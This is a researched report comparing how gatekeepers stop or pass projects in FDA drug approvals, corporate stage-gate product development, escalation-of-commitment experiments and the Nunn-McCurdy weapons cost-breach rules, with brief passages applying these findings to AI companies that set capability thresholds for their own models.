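Elamipretide treats Barth syndrome, a rare inherited disease that weakens the heart and muscles. The FDA refused to approve it in May 2025. Pink Sheet's *Complete Response Letters* reported that the FDA then appeared willing to grant accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence of benefit while it runs a further trial to confirm it. The FDA appeared willing to do this even before that trial had begun enrolling patients. The drug's developer, Stealth, wanted a two-month review of its new application, which it said it needed to survive. The FDA granted accelerated approval in September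 2025, four months after the refusal.

That is much faster than the 435-day median. The outcome was a hold followed by a conditional pass. The case also shows how a delay can kill a project without anyone deciding to end it, because a small company with one main drug may run out of money while it waits. Investors seem to expect this. In the sample of 39 public holds on cancer drugs, small and medium-sized companies lost a median of 15% of their market value after a toxicity hold, while large ones lost nothing.

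### Why an outside gatekeeper rarely ends a project

A company that drops one of its drugs can spend the money it saves on another. The FDA doesn't fund the drugs it reviews, so ending a project frees up no money for it. It only has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for the sponsor to take the next step. When the evidence falls short, the FDA can ask for more and leave the sponsor to decide whether another trial is worth the cost.

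By the time a sponsor applies for approval, it has usually paid for the most expensive trials, and one more study may be cheap compared with the potential sales. It therefore has a strong reason to reapply if it is turned down, and it cannot lawfully sell the drug without approval.

Sponsors can still put pressure on the regulator. Regenxbio sued the FDA in November 2019 over holds on a gene therapy for eye disease, arguing that the agency had given no reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, though the dates alone don't show that the lawsuit was the cause. In 2023 two members of Congress complained that the FDA's biologics centre was imposing holds on cell and gene therapies over issues it might have settled by talking to sponsors. The centre's director blamed inexperienced sponsors and incomplete applications, among other causes, and said the centre's workload also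 played a part.

An AI company that applies a capability threshold to its own model has both a drug company's commercial interest in approval and the FDA's power to decide. It can also rewrite the test, which a drug company can't do. The FDA's rates are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how often such a company would stop a model that customers want. The FDA's experience is a better guide to what happens after a stop. If the objection is to missing safeguards or weak evidence, developers will usually try to add the safeguards or strengthen the evidence, and the result will be a delay.

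### What the published refusal letters add

Until recently, outsiders knew about most refusals only from what companies chose to disclose. Pink Sheet's *Reader, Be Wary* describes an FDA analysis which found that companies rarely gave the full reasons for a refusal. The FDA began to change this in July 2025 by publishing more than 200 refusal letters in one database (Eglovitch 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). All of them concerned products that the FDA later approved, so this first batch can't be used to estimate how often refused drugs eventually succeed.

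In September 2025, the FDA added letters for drugs it had not approved and promised to release new ones promptly, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for drug and device regulation. But the FDA paused real-time release in April 2026 (Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*), and disclosures still appeared to be on hold in November (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* think publishing the letters has made it harder for companies to give accounts that differ from the FDA's, although the FDA redacts parts of them.

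The FDA's judgement can differ widely from the sponsor's. It turned down Summit's lung cancer drug ivonescimab on 13 November 2026 and a Capricor product a week later. Hobbs (2026) points out in *Watchdog Wednesday* that both companies had a positive result on their trial's main measure. Hobbs argues that the FDA's warnings are usually visible well before the refusal.

### Applications that never reach a decision

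Some sponsors withdraw when they expect a refusal. *New drug submissions in Canada* covers 272 new active substances that Health Canada, the national regulator, considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. Health Canada approved 257 and issued a formal negative decision on only two submissions. Sponsors withdrew 14 submissions, 11 of them after the regulator had found problems that would have ruled out approval. A count of formal refusals would therefore miss most of the cases in which the regulator's objections stopped a drug. Withdrawal seems to be rarer in the United States, where Sacks and colleagues excluded only seven of 332 applications because sponsors had withdrawn them before the FDA acted.

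The FDA can also refuse to accept an application for review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* that it did so for 98 of 2,475 applications, or 4%. About 84% of the reasons were scientific deficiencies rather than matters of form. Companies publicly disclosed only 16 of the 103 refusal letters, so these early refusals are even harder to see from outside than the later ones.

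Sponsors have many chances to redesign a weak application before they file it. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA received about 5,200 requests for meetings with sponsors and 157 marketing applications. Pink Sheet's *When Oncology NDAs Fail, Clinical Benefit Is Often In Question* reports the FDA's conclusion that meetings before submission could have dealt with common flaws in failed cancer applications, such as trials that measured the wrong outcome. This suggests that some of those chances were missed, and the number of meetings doesn't show how many sponsors took the FDA's advice. Better preparation would help explain the rise in first-cycle approvals, but so would a more lenient regulator, and we can't tell the two apart from approval rates alone.

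## Company product development: gates run by the sponsor's own managers

A company that makes shampoo or machine parts usually doesn't need approval from a regulator like the FDA before it sells a new product. Its own managers decide whether to keep spending the company's money on a project, as an AI company's managers do. They mainly ask whether the product will sell.

### The process from idea to launch

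Cooper created the Stage-Gate process in the late 1980s after studying firms that had succeeded and firms that had failed at developing new products, according to Bergmann and Smolnik's *Structuring and managing the new product development process*. The process typically has five stages, each with a gate before it. The first gate screens raw ideas. Those that pass get a quick scoping study, and those that pass the second gate get a full business case with market research and a financial forecast. The third gate, "go to development", opens the first stage that costs serious money. The last two gates let the project into testing and then onto the market. Some time after launch, the company reviews how the product did.

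Cooper compares the process to buying options on an investment. Each stage costs more than the one before, so the company spends a little on information before deciding whether to spend more. Gatekeepers apply "must-meet" criteria, which can end a project on their own, and "should-meet" criteria, which help rank the projects that remain. Cooper recommends that gatekeepers score each project separately, then view all the scores together on a screen and debate the differences before deciding. In his example, 65 points out of 100 is a pass.

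The senior managers who act as gatekeepers usually come from marketing, finance, R&D and manufacturing, according to North Carolina State University's *Finding good ideas* (2009). Their rank often depends on how much money is at stake. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012), a survey of 211 businesses, describes firms in which lower-level staff run the idea screen and senior people decide on development and launch. The gatekeepers changed from gate to gate in 35% of the businesses and never changed in 26%. About 29% had not clearly designated any gatekeepers.

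Estimates of how many firms use stage gates vary widely. *The Stage-Gate Model*, a page from Stage-Gate International, which sells the method, puts the share at 88% of American firms that develop new products, and Cooper has put it at about 75%. Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues (2023), in *Best practices in new product development and innovation*, asked companies which of several kinds of process they used, and only 36.8% picked a cross-functional stage-gate process. Another 21.1% used reviews by separate departments, 15.9% used an agile process of short repeated cycles, and the rest had an informal process or none. Most respondents were European, which may explain part of the gap.

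### How many launches succeed

Knudsen and colleagues reported on the latest of five surveys by the Product Development and Management Association (PDMA), a professional body for product developers. Griffin (1997) reported on the 1995 survey, and Barczak, Griffin and Kahn (2009) reported on the 2004 survey. *The Best vs. the Rest* (Markham and Lee, 2013) reported on the 2012 survey, which covered 24 countries.

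| Survey | Responses | Launched products that succeeded | Launched products that succeeded on profit | Ideas needed for one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 189 | 58.0% | 55.0% | 11.0 |
| 1995 | 383 | 59.0% | 54.6% | 6.6 |
| 2004 | 416 | 59.0% | 54.2% | 7.0 |
| 2012 | 453 | 61.0% | 56.1% | 4.5 for the best firms, 11.4 for the rest |
| 2021 | 651 | 59.6% | 55.6% | Not reported |

About three in five product launches succeed, and that rate has hardly changed in 30 years. Between 1990 and 2004, the share of survey respondents with a formal development process rose from 54.5% to 69.0%, but the launch success rate rose by only one percentage point. If companies had become better at selecting successful projects as gates spread, the success rate should have risen more. Companies may also have taken on harder projects or raised their standards, and the surveys can't rule that out because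 each business defines success for itself.

Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt found similar results when they benchmarked 105 business units. Bergmann and Smolnik cite an average success rate of 60.2% from that study, with the bottom fifth of businesses failing about three and a half times as often as the top fifth.

The respondents are not a random sample of companies. The 1990 survey covered only PDMA members, and about two-thirds of respondents in 1995 and 2004 were members. PDMA's *Summary* of the first results from 2004 says the questionnaire took 30 to 60 minutes and calls the response rate among members admirable, but doesn't give the number. Knudsen and colleagues' article gives no response rate for 2021 either. People who spend that long on a questionnaire probably work at companies that take product development seriously, and companies that closed because their products failed can't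 respond. Both effects would raise the reported success rate.

In 2021, 75.3% of the best firms' launches succeeded, compared with 51.4% for the rest. Part of this gap comes from how PDMA defines the best firms, because its definition includes a high average score on four measures, one of which is the launch success rate.

Business writers often give a much gloomier figure, that 80% or more of new products fail. Castellion and Markham's *New Product Failure Rates* (2013) calls this a myth and says that studies since 1977 have put the failure rate at 40% or less. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. Oregon State University's *85 Percent of New Food Products Fail* traces the 85% figure to Nielsen data reported in 2014, which counted how many packaged consumer goods launched in the United States were still on the market two years later. By that measure, a product that met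 its sales target and left the shelves after 18 months would be a failure, even though a manager might call it a success.

### Where projects stop

Launch success rates cover only the projects that passed every gate. *The Math That is Working Against You and Your Idea*, from Eureka Ranch, a consultancy that helps companies invent products, gives a survival curve for the earlier stages. It presents the figures as industry benchmarks without naming their source. The last column below compares the low end of each range with the low end of the next, and does the same for the high ends.

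| After this stage | Ideas left out of 100 | Ideas lost during the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Idea screening | 54–78 | 22–46 |
| Business analysis | 39–55 | 15–23 |
| Development | 26–42 | 13 |
| Testing and validation | 18–32 | 8–10 |
| Commercialisation | 10–27 | 5–8 |

The PDMA surveys allow a rough check of the curve. If 10 to 27 of every 100 ideas reach the market and 60% of launches succeed, a company needs about 6 to 17 ideas for each success. From 1990 to 2004, PDMA counted 6.6 to 11, which is within that range, so the curve is at least plausible.

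Of the 73 to 90 ideas that never launch, between 45 and 61 stop before development begins. So roughly two-thirds of the stops happen at the screening and business-case gates, when the company has spent little on an idea and few people are working on it.

Estimates of how many projects stop after that depend on where the count starts. Cooper quotes a PDMA estimate that one in four projects entering development becomes a commercial success, and PDMA's *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* puts the share at 30%. With 60% of launches succeeding, those figures imply that between 42% and 50% of projects reach the market, so at least half stop during development or testing. Cooper's older study, *Project NewProd*, gives a much lower share of projects stopped, probably because his count begins later, with products whose development was already well advanced. Out of 100 products developed,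 companies killed 21.9 before launch, 18.7 failed commercially and 59.4 succeeded.

### Where "3,000 ideas for one success" comes from

The best-known survival curve, from Stevens and Burley's *3,000 Raw Ideas* (1997), is much steeper. Schramm's *Calling All Creative Spirits! We Need 6,000 New Ideas* gives the odds of success at each stage, so one can calculate how many projects a company needs at that stage for one success.

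| Stage | Number needed for one success | Share that reaches the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ideas | 3,000 | 10% |
| Ideas submitted for a patent | 300 | 42% |
| Small projects | 125 | 7% |
| Early development | 9 | 44% |
| Major development | 4 | 42% |
| Launch | 1.7 | 60% succeed |

Stevens and Burley assembled the curve from four kinds of evidence: patents, projects in large companies, venture capital and independent inventors. The patent calculation starts with a rule of thumb that inventors have at least ten raw ideas for every one they submit to a patent department. Of 100 submissions, 37.5 become patents. Professional invention managers estimated that 5–10% of patents have at least marginal commercial value, and Stevens and Burley used 8%. That leaves 3 of the 100 submissions, or 9 of every 300. At ten ideas per submission, 300 submissions represent 3,000 raw ideas, so a rate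 of one success per 3,000 ideas requires that only one of those nine inventions be a real success.

Most of the attrition happens at the 10% and 7% steps, which are the least well measured. The 10% is the rule of thumb, and the 7% is close to the 8% that experts estimated. Gatekeepers never decide on most of the 3,000 ideas. Inventors drop many of them after talking to a colleague, searching the literature or running a lab test that fails.

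The ratio also covers only substantially new products, the kind a company might patent. PDMA's surveys include improved versions of existing products, which is partly why they find that companies need far fewer ideas. In Wellspring's *Innovation and New Product Development (NPD) Q&A with Bob Cooper*, Cooper gives ratios of 60 to 1 for raw ideas and 7 or 9 to 1 for early concepts. He says an "idea" is very hard to define, and that most firms would start counting at the third gate, once they have approved a business case.

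The meaning of the 3,000 figure changed as other writers repeated it. *From good ideas to actual businesses* (McGrath, 2007) describes it as the number of ideas needed for one commercial launch, although Stevens and Burley meant one success. Neither version is a base rate for how often a formal gate stops projects, because most of the ideas are dropped before they reach one.

### Radical and incremental projects

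PDMA's *Introduction to the Survey* defines radical innovations as products that are new to the world. Incremental ones include small improvements, cost reductions and existing products aimed at a new market. PDMA's *Gates Types and Their Components* reports that radical projects drop out only marginally faster than incremental ones. One might expect a larger difference, since the company knows less about whether a radical product's technology will work or anyone will buy it.

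Schmidt, Sarangee and Montoya studied the practices of 425 PDMA members and found that companies used more review points for radical projects than for incremental ones, but fewer criteria at each (*Finding good ideas*). Montoya suggests that managers probably don't know which criteria to use, so they may kill radical ideas regardless of merit. The study also found that a good evaluation at the first review was closely linked to a product's later success, while good evaluations at later reviews mattered less.

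Financial criteria count against radical projects because those projects take longer to launch. Eureka Ranch puts the typical time from planning to launch at 102 weeks for a radical project and 48 for an incremental one. In its example, a product that earns $1 million a year for five years is worth $3.79 million today at a 10% discount rate if the income starts in the first year, but $3.13 million, or 17% less, if it starts in the third. Cooper and Edgett say some firms avoid the problem by sending their more innovative projects through a separate process with fewer stages and less emphasis on financial forecasts.

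### Gates that rarely kill anything

Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt studied 105 business units, using a survey and their own experience as consultants, and concluded that one of the best practices in product development is to have demanding gates at which projects are actually killed. According to the University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 9*, which summarises the study, some of the businesses held the kind of progress meetings that Cooper complains of and rarely ended a project.

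In about half of the 211 businesses in Cooper and Edgett's later survey, gate meetings didn't produce decisions and served mostly as project updates. Gatekeepers in about half of the businesses commonly cancelled meetings or failed to turn up, and only 37.3% of businesses said their gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions. So at most about half of the businesses had gates that could be called demanding. The true share is probably lower, because gatekeepers can make a decision at every meeting without ever stopping a project.

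About 85% of the best-performing firms had written kill criteria, compared with a quarter of the worst. The published percentages fit groups of only 20 best and 27 worst performers, so one firm would move the best group's figure by five points. The same respondents rated both their company's results and its gates, so their opinion of one may have influenced their rating of the other. Good gates may improve results, but successful companies may also find it easier to kill projects because they have better ones to fund. Knudsen and colleagues found that the best firms in 2021 were more willing to make kill decisions, but they warn that their methods can't establish cause.

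Cooper and Edgett also have a commercial interest in finding that weak gates are common, because they earn money by helping companies fix them. They run the Product Development Institute, which owns the Stage-Gate trademark, and they recruited respondents partly from its mailing list. The consultancy McKinsey reaches the same conclusion in *Make milestones matter with ‘decision gates’*, but it also sells advice on the subject. A better reason to believe the finding is that it comes from managers describing their own meetings, and they had little to gain by admitting that the meetings were ineffective. The finding still rests on their descriptions rather than on a count of projects killed at each gate.

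Cooper blames the shortage of kills on the momentum that projects gather from company politics, pressure from executives, enthusiasm and money already spent. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) found in *Stuck in the Past* that managers can persist with a failing product even if they had no part in the original decision to approve it.

This seems to conflict with the survival figures, in which half or more of the projects that enter development never reach the market. But as in drug development, projects can drop out without a gatekeeper stopping them. In the overloaded companies that Cooper describes, some projects have less than one full-time person working on them. Such a project can run late, lose its remaining staff to more urgent work and end without anyone deciding to kill it. Lifecycle Insights' *Disposition Rates of Product Development Projects*, based on a 2015 survey with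 760 respondents, reports that 45% of companies' development projects were either cancelled or missed their launch date. The figure doesn't separate cancellations from delays or show how many of either began with a decision at a gate.

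## Why weak projects pass and sound ones are sometimes killed

Survival figures don't show whether gatekeepers stopped the right projects. Gatekeepers can pass a project that will fail, which researchers call a commission error, or kill one that would have succeeded, an omission error. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) note in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* that omission errors are harder to measure. A company often discovers that it killed a good project only when a competitor succeeds with something similar.

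### How a stricter test trades one error for the other

Suppose 100 projects reach a gate, and 40 of them would succeed if the company launched them. The gatekeepers score each project out of 100. The scores are useful but imperfect, so some sound projects score badly and some weak ones score well. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Pass mark of 50 | Pass mark of 65 |
|---|---|---|
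| Sound projects passed | 36 | 28 |
| Sound projects killed (omission errors) | 4 | 12 |
| Weak projects passed (commission errors) | 30 | 12 |
| Weak projects killed | 30 | 48 |

Raising the pass mark from 50 to 65 stops 18 more weak projects but kills 8 more sound ones. The change is worth making if killing a sound project is less than 2.25 times as bad as passing a weak one (18 divided by 8). A drug company that can pay for many failures with one success may prefer the lower mark. If a weak project could injure people, the higher mark is easier to justify.

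The company would probably notice the higher success rate but not the eight additional sound projects it gave up. At the lower mark, 36 of the 66 projects that pass succeed, or 55%. At the higher mark, 28 of 40 succeed, or 70%. To reduce both errors at once, the company needs better evidence or gatekeepers who judge it more accurately.

### Experiments with failing products

Escalation of commitment means continuing to fund a failing project because of what has already gone into it. Much of the research follows a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw. Students chose one of two divisions of a fictional company to receive $10 million for research, learned how the division had done over the next five years, and then split another $20 million between the two. Students whose division had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, while those whose division had done well gave it 46.0%.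 Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, object that the case didn't contain enough information to tell which division deserved the money, so neither group was clearly wrong.

Later experiments dealt with this objection by making it clear that stopping was the better choice. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports an experiment in which senior executives decided whether to continue with a new industrial valve that had sold poorly. Given the same financial information, all 20 academic experts consulted chose to stop. In a control condition, used as the benchmark for judging remedies, 14 of 41 executives (34%) continued. In the other conditions, between 45% and 100% did. Some of the persistence therefore probably came from misreading the figures or liking the gamble rather than from earlier commitment.

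Biyalogorsky and colleagues gave a similar case to 142 people, about two-thirds of them MBA students and the rest mid-level managers. The company had to decide whether to spend $2.5 million to launch the valve. Some participants made this decision themselves and knew that a success would put them on the fast track to senior management. Others gave anonymous opinions while a fictional boss decided. The 130 participants who launched the valve or thought it likely to succeed then learned that after two years it had a much smaller market share than forecast, because of a production problem that the company couldn't fix. The company would make more by selling the equipment than it could expect to earn by continuing. Of these 130 participants, 68 (52%) chose to continue.

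The researchers also measured participants' beliefs before and after the bad news. People who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how participants rated the valve's prospects after the news. Early optimism mattered more, and participants who had first judged the product more favourably also rated its disappointing results more highly.

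Participants also changed how much each result counted. They had read that market share accounted for 70% of the valve's financial success and market growth for only 8%. Share had turned out worse than forecast, and growth better. Participants tended to give more weight to factors with good results and less to those with bad ones, although nothing in the case had changed the factors' importance. A gatekeeper can do this while sincerely trying to follow the criteria, and so change the test after seeing the results.

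Participants in both valve experiments decided only once whether to stop. In *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, Schmidt (1996) had 285 part-time MBA students, with an average of 7.2 years of work experience, make three such decisions in a case about car sensors. The same case appears in a 2002 article by Schmidt and Calantone. The decisions came after an initial market and technical assessment, after development and testing, and after launch. At each gate, the product fell further short of management's targets for sales, profit and market share. About half the participants had chosen the product themselves, and the others had taken it over from someone else. Schmidt also varied how innovative the product was and how credible the source of the figures was.

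At the first gate, 84.4% of participants who had chosen the product continued, compared with 69.4% of those who had inherited it. Participants were also more lenient with innovative products. At the second gate, 43.3% continued with the innovative product and 29.6% with the less innovative one, although the two products had identical figures. By the third gate, none of these factors made a significant difference.

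The share of all participants who continued fell from about 77% at the first gate to about 36% at the second. Participants responded to bad news, but by then the fictional company had paid for development and testing. A large share of the participants who inherited the project also continued at the first gate, which suggests that personal responsibility was only part of the problem. The credibility of the source had no significant effect at any gate.

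### Do people keep to rules they set themselves?

A stopping rule is an advance commitment to end a project if it misses a stated target. In principle, it prevents a gatekeeper from changing the target after seeing the results. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports tests of five decision aids, including two kinds of stopping rule. Executives who wrote their own rule at launch were not much less likely to persist with a failing product, and better information didn't help much either. The most effective aids were a rule written by someone else and a new person to decide whether to stop. The new decision-maker worked slightly better, but neither aid reduced persistence to the level in the control condition.

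Biyalogorsky and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, add that some executives ignored the stopping rule they had stated, but don't report how many. Even the executives who followed their rules may have gained little from them, since someone optimistic about a product is likely to set a target that seems easy to meet.

Nickel and colleagues summarise a 2024 pair of experiments by Lee and colleagues. Among 208 participants, escalation was highest when people had set the goal themselves, lower when someone had assigned it to them, and lowest when they had inherited it. Personal responsibility did not explain the pattern.

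Rules set by someone else can also fail. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave the valve case to 128 MBA students and told some of them that the product must hold at least 25% of the market. Its share was 25.25% after one year and 23.75% after two, so under the rule the company should have dropped it. Yet participants who knew the rule were more likely to continue than those who didn't, and they rated the results as less bad (4.17 versus 5.03 on a nine-point scale).

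Liang's explanation is that the 25% target replaced the product's more ambitious original goals. A result that was poor by the original standard looked like a near miss by the new one, and people try harder when a goal seems close. Liang tested only a narrow miss, so the finding doesn't show that stopping rules fail when a product falls far short. A rule is likely to be weakest when the result is close to the line, because that is where people can most easily argue about whether it counts as a miss.

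An AI company that can rewrite its own capability threshold is in much the same position as the executives who wrote their own rules. The experimental evidence suggests that such a threshold should be less binding than one set by an outsider. Publishing the threshold could make it more binding, because the company may face consequences for ignoring it, whereas the executives in the experiment had no customers, employees or governments watching them. Employees who want to stop a project can also cite a public rule. The experiments didn't test either effect.

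### Does a new decision-maker help?

The argument for having someone new decide is that they have no past decision to defend. In Liang's experiment, people who had not launched the valve were more likely to stop it than those who had, but only when there was no stopping rule. When there was a rule and the product had narrowly failed it, newcomers were also drawn into continuing. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a study of commercial lending by McNamara, Moon and Bromiley in which changing the person in charge reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

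If early optimism causes much of the problem, replacing the project leader helps only if the successor is less optimistic, and a colleague who has read the same hopeful forecasts may not be. Biyalogorsky and colleagues therefore recommend someone with no prior beliefs about the project, who is harder to find than someone who didn't make the original decision. An independent reviewer who first sees the project at the gate would come closest.

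It may sometimes be better to keep the same decision maker. *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) presented the initial information in the form of real options, which treats a first investment as an option on later ones, as Cooper does. People who received the information this way saw bad news about a key event as more negative and more important. They were then less likely to persist than people who had not been involved in the first decision. The early information may have taught them which event to watch for, whereas early involvement ordinarily gives people a reason to hope the project will succeed.

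### How well the findings have replicated

Staw's result has a poor replication record. Armstrong and colleagues adapted his case to advertising and product design decisions and ran seven comparisons with 365 participants. On average, people put 54.1% of the new money into their original choice when it had done badly and 55.2% when it had done well, which shows no sign of escalation overall. They also cite an earlier attempt to repeat part of Staw's experiment, in which 96 participants who had received bad news reinvested only 46%.

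More recent attempts have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports that its 365 participants simply invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw's claims about personal responsibility.

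At least one remedy has also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, covers a 1992 comparison of ways to reduce escalation. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat its results on accountability, meaning whether people expect to answer for their decision process or for the project's outcome. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could but didn't find the original effects.

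These failures mostly weaken the idea that people put more money into a project because they chose it and it is doing badly. They matter less for the valve experiments, which tested whether people stop a product when stopping is plainly the better choice. Biyalogorsky and colleagues had already concluded that personal responsibility was not the main cause. But Liang's results on newcomers and on a narrowly missed rule come from a single classroom study and would need repeating before anyone relied on them. All of these experiments used fictional companies, and participants had no money of their own in the product.

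### Venture capital: gates with real money

Venture capital firms invest in young companies in rounds. Each round works as a gate, because the firm decides whether to put in more money. The investors are experienced and keep part of the profit, which should make them better at stopping than students with an imaginary budget.

Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, examined why such firms nevertheless avoid ending unsuccessful investments. According to Thought Sparks, a newsletter by one of Guler's colleagues, expected returns fell over successive rounds, yet firms became less likely to end an investment for poor performance. The likely reasons it gives are internal politics, the wish to look good in front of colleagues, reluctance to admit defeat and concern for money already spent.

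Part of this has a more innocent explanation. Firms that have already dropped the worst companies should end fewer investments in later rounds, and a lower return may be reasonable on a company that has become less risky. But a companion study, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), suggests that firms also responded less to evidence when companies were doing badly. Among American companies founded between 1989 and 1993, signs of progress, such as the number of patents, predicted further investment in those that had succeeded by 2004 but not in those that had failed.

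A venture capitalist's account in AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* (2015) fits this pattern. Most of the firm's defensive investments, made to protect money it had already put in, turned out to be marginal or bad. The investor had learned about sunk costs at business school 25 years earlier but still made the mistake repeatedly. The firm now tries to judge each round only by the return on the new money. But the investor adds that reputation matters in a small industry, which gives investors a reason to keep funding a company whose prospects are poor. A decision that looks like a bias when judged on one investment may therefore make sense for the firm as a whole.

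### How gates kill sound projects

Researchers have studied omission errors less, but a gate can cause them even when the gatekeepers judge the evidence fairly. *Get fat fast* (2010) describes how this happens in projects such as software development, where teams usually underestimate the work at first because new tasks and customer requirements emerge later. Managers also tend to overestimate how quickly they can assemble a productive team.

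Because the stage-gate approach keeps early spending low, a small, overworked team comes under heavy schedule pressure, and people leave. The team misses its first-stage targets, the delay carries over into the second stage, and managers eventually conclude that the project isn't viable. Their conclusion fits the evidence at the gate, but the company's own funding policy helped produce it. The proposed remedy is to spend slightly more at the beginning and focus on building the team before controlling costs. The analysis explains how gates can kill viable projects but includes no estimate of how often they do.

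This also complicates the advice to be tougher at gates. Killing a late project avoids further losses if the project is weak, but if projects are late because the company understaffed them, a stricter deadline will kill more sound ones without making the gate better at identifying weak ones.

Past errors can also affect how a gatekeeper judges the next project. Nickel and colleagues asked 126 managers experienced in product decisions to imagine running reviews at a sensor manufacturer. Some read that they had supported an earlier product that then failed. Others read that they had advised against launching an earlier product and that a competitor had succeeded with a similar one. All of them then reviewed a new product that missed every target, with expected annual profits of €250,000 against a required €500,000.

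Managers who had supposedly killed a good product were more willing to fund the failing one than those who had supposedly backed a bad product, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effect was small to moderate. The experiment had no group without an earlier mistake, so it can't show whether killing a good product made managers more lenient or backing a bad one made them stricter. Either way, a gatekeeper's standard may depend partly on which mistake they made last.

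## Weapons and public works: automatic triggers with a waiver

One way to stop gatekeepers from shifting a standard is to write it into law as a number. Congress did this for US weapons buying in 1982 with the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Department of Defense to tell Congress when the unit cost of a major weapons programme grows past set percentages. Since 2009 the law has also required the department to end any programme that passes the higher percentage, unless the Secretary of Defense grants a waiver by certifying in writing that the programme should continue.

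### From cost growth to certification

The law measures unit cost in two ways. One divides the total cost of development, procurement and construction by the number of units, and the other divides only the procurement cost. The law compares each measure with the programme's current cost estimate, which the department can revise at certain points, and with the original estimate from the start of full development. A breach occurs when either measure exceeds either estimate by more than the law allows.

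| Type of breach | Growth over the current estimate | Growth over the original estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

Suppose the Air Force plans to buy 100 aircraft, with $2 billion for development and $8 billion for procurement, so each costs $100 million. If the total rises to $12.5 billion, the unit cost rises 25% to $125 million, which is a critical breach.

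The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, updated in 2016, sets out the procedure. Programme managers report unit costs every quarter, and must report immediately if they have reason to think a breach has happened. A senior official in the Army, Navy or Air Force decides whether it has. The department then notifies Congress, usually within 45 days, explaining the cause and naming the people responsible for controlling costs. It does not have to do anything more if the breach is classed as significant.

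After a critical breach, the department has to find the root cause and estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, finishing a modified version, or buying an alternative. The Secretary has 60 days from the formal cost report to certify the programme. The process can take 255 days or more from when the manager first suspects a breach.

To certify, the Secretary must find that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the programme matters more than those whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its managers can control further cost growth. A certified programme must restructure to address the cause of the overrun. It normally also loses its latest milestone approval, the decision that let it enter its current stage, and needs a new one before it can freely sign contracts.

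### What the percentages miss

Officials can influence the figures a numerical trigger depends on. The department could avoid a breach by revising a programme's estimate upwards until Congress added the original estimate as a second baseline in the 2006 defence authorisation act. *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, shows that the loophole had hidden many breaches. Of the 17 breaches in the cost reports for 2005, the first to reflect the change, 13 were of the original baseline.

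The trigger also produces false alarms, because cutting an order spreads the development cost over fewer units. The Army cut its order for Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264 after reassessing its needs, and the unit cost rose by nearly 200% while the programme's total cost fell by 36%. Since 2012 the law has let such programmes keep their milestone approval if the cut was not a response to rising costs, delays or technical trouble. That condition matters because officials can blame a smaller order for cost growth that has other causes. The Pentagon at first attributed the DDG-1000 destroyer's breach to a cut from ten ships to three. The root-cause analysis found that the programme had also taken on ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start.

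Other overruns never set off the trigger. The first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had each grown in cost by more than 22%, but the law measures cost growth across the whole class, which had not breached. GAO calculated that 13 more programmes would have breached in 2009, nine of them critically, if the percentages had applied to research and development costs alone.

### How many programmes ended

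GAO counted 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009, in 47 of 134 major programmes, so about a third breached at least once. Thirty-nine of the breaches were critical. The department declined to certify only two programmes, the Navy Area missile defence system and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. Five others that had breached also ended, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason.

The Congressional Research Service counted 24 critical breaches between 2007 and 2015, using a Pentagon list from June 2015. It names two further programmes that ended after one, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of vehicle-mounted radios. VH-71 is also among GAO's five unclear cases. The two sources overlap for three years, and one programme that GAO recorded as a significant breach later became a critical one. Allowing for both gives this count:

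| Period | Critical breaches | Programmes ended after one | Termination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 (GAO) | 39 | 2 | 5% |
| 2007–2015 (Congressional Research Service) | 24 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 1997–2015 (combined) | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |

Adding GAO's four remaining unclear cases would double the combined rate to 15%. That is probably too high, because GAO doesn't say that all four breaches were critical. So the department let at least 85% of critical breaches pass, and probably more than 90%.

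The 2009 law's presumption that a programme ends after a critical breach seems to have made little difference. The department terminated two programmes after 32 critical breaches before the law (6%), and two after 21 breaches that it dealt with under the new rule or that occurred shortly before it (10%). One more termination in the first group, or one fewer in the second, would close most of the gap.

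Certification didn't always prevent further breaches. Eighteen of the 47 programmes breached more than once, and the Space Based Infrared System High, a missile-warning satellite programme, did so four times. Of those 18, only the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter was not certified after a critical breach.

### The Sentinel missile

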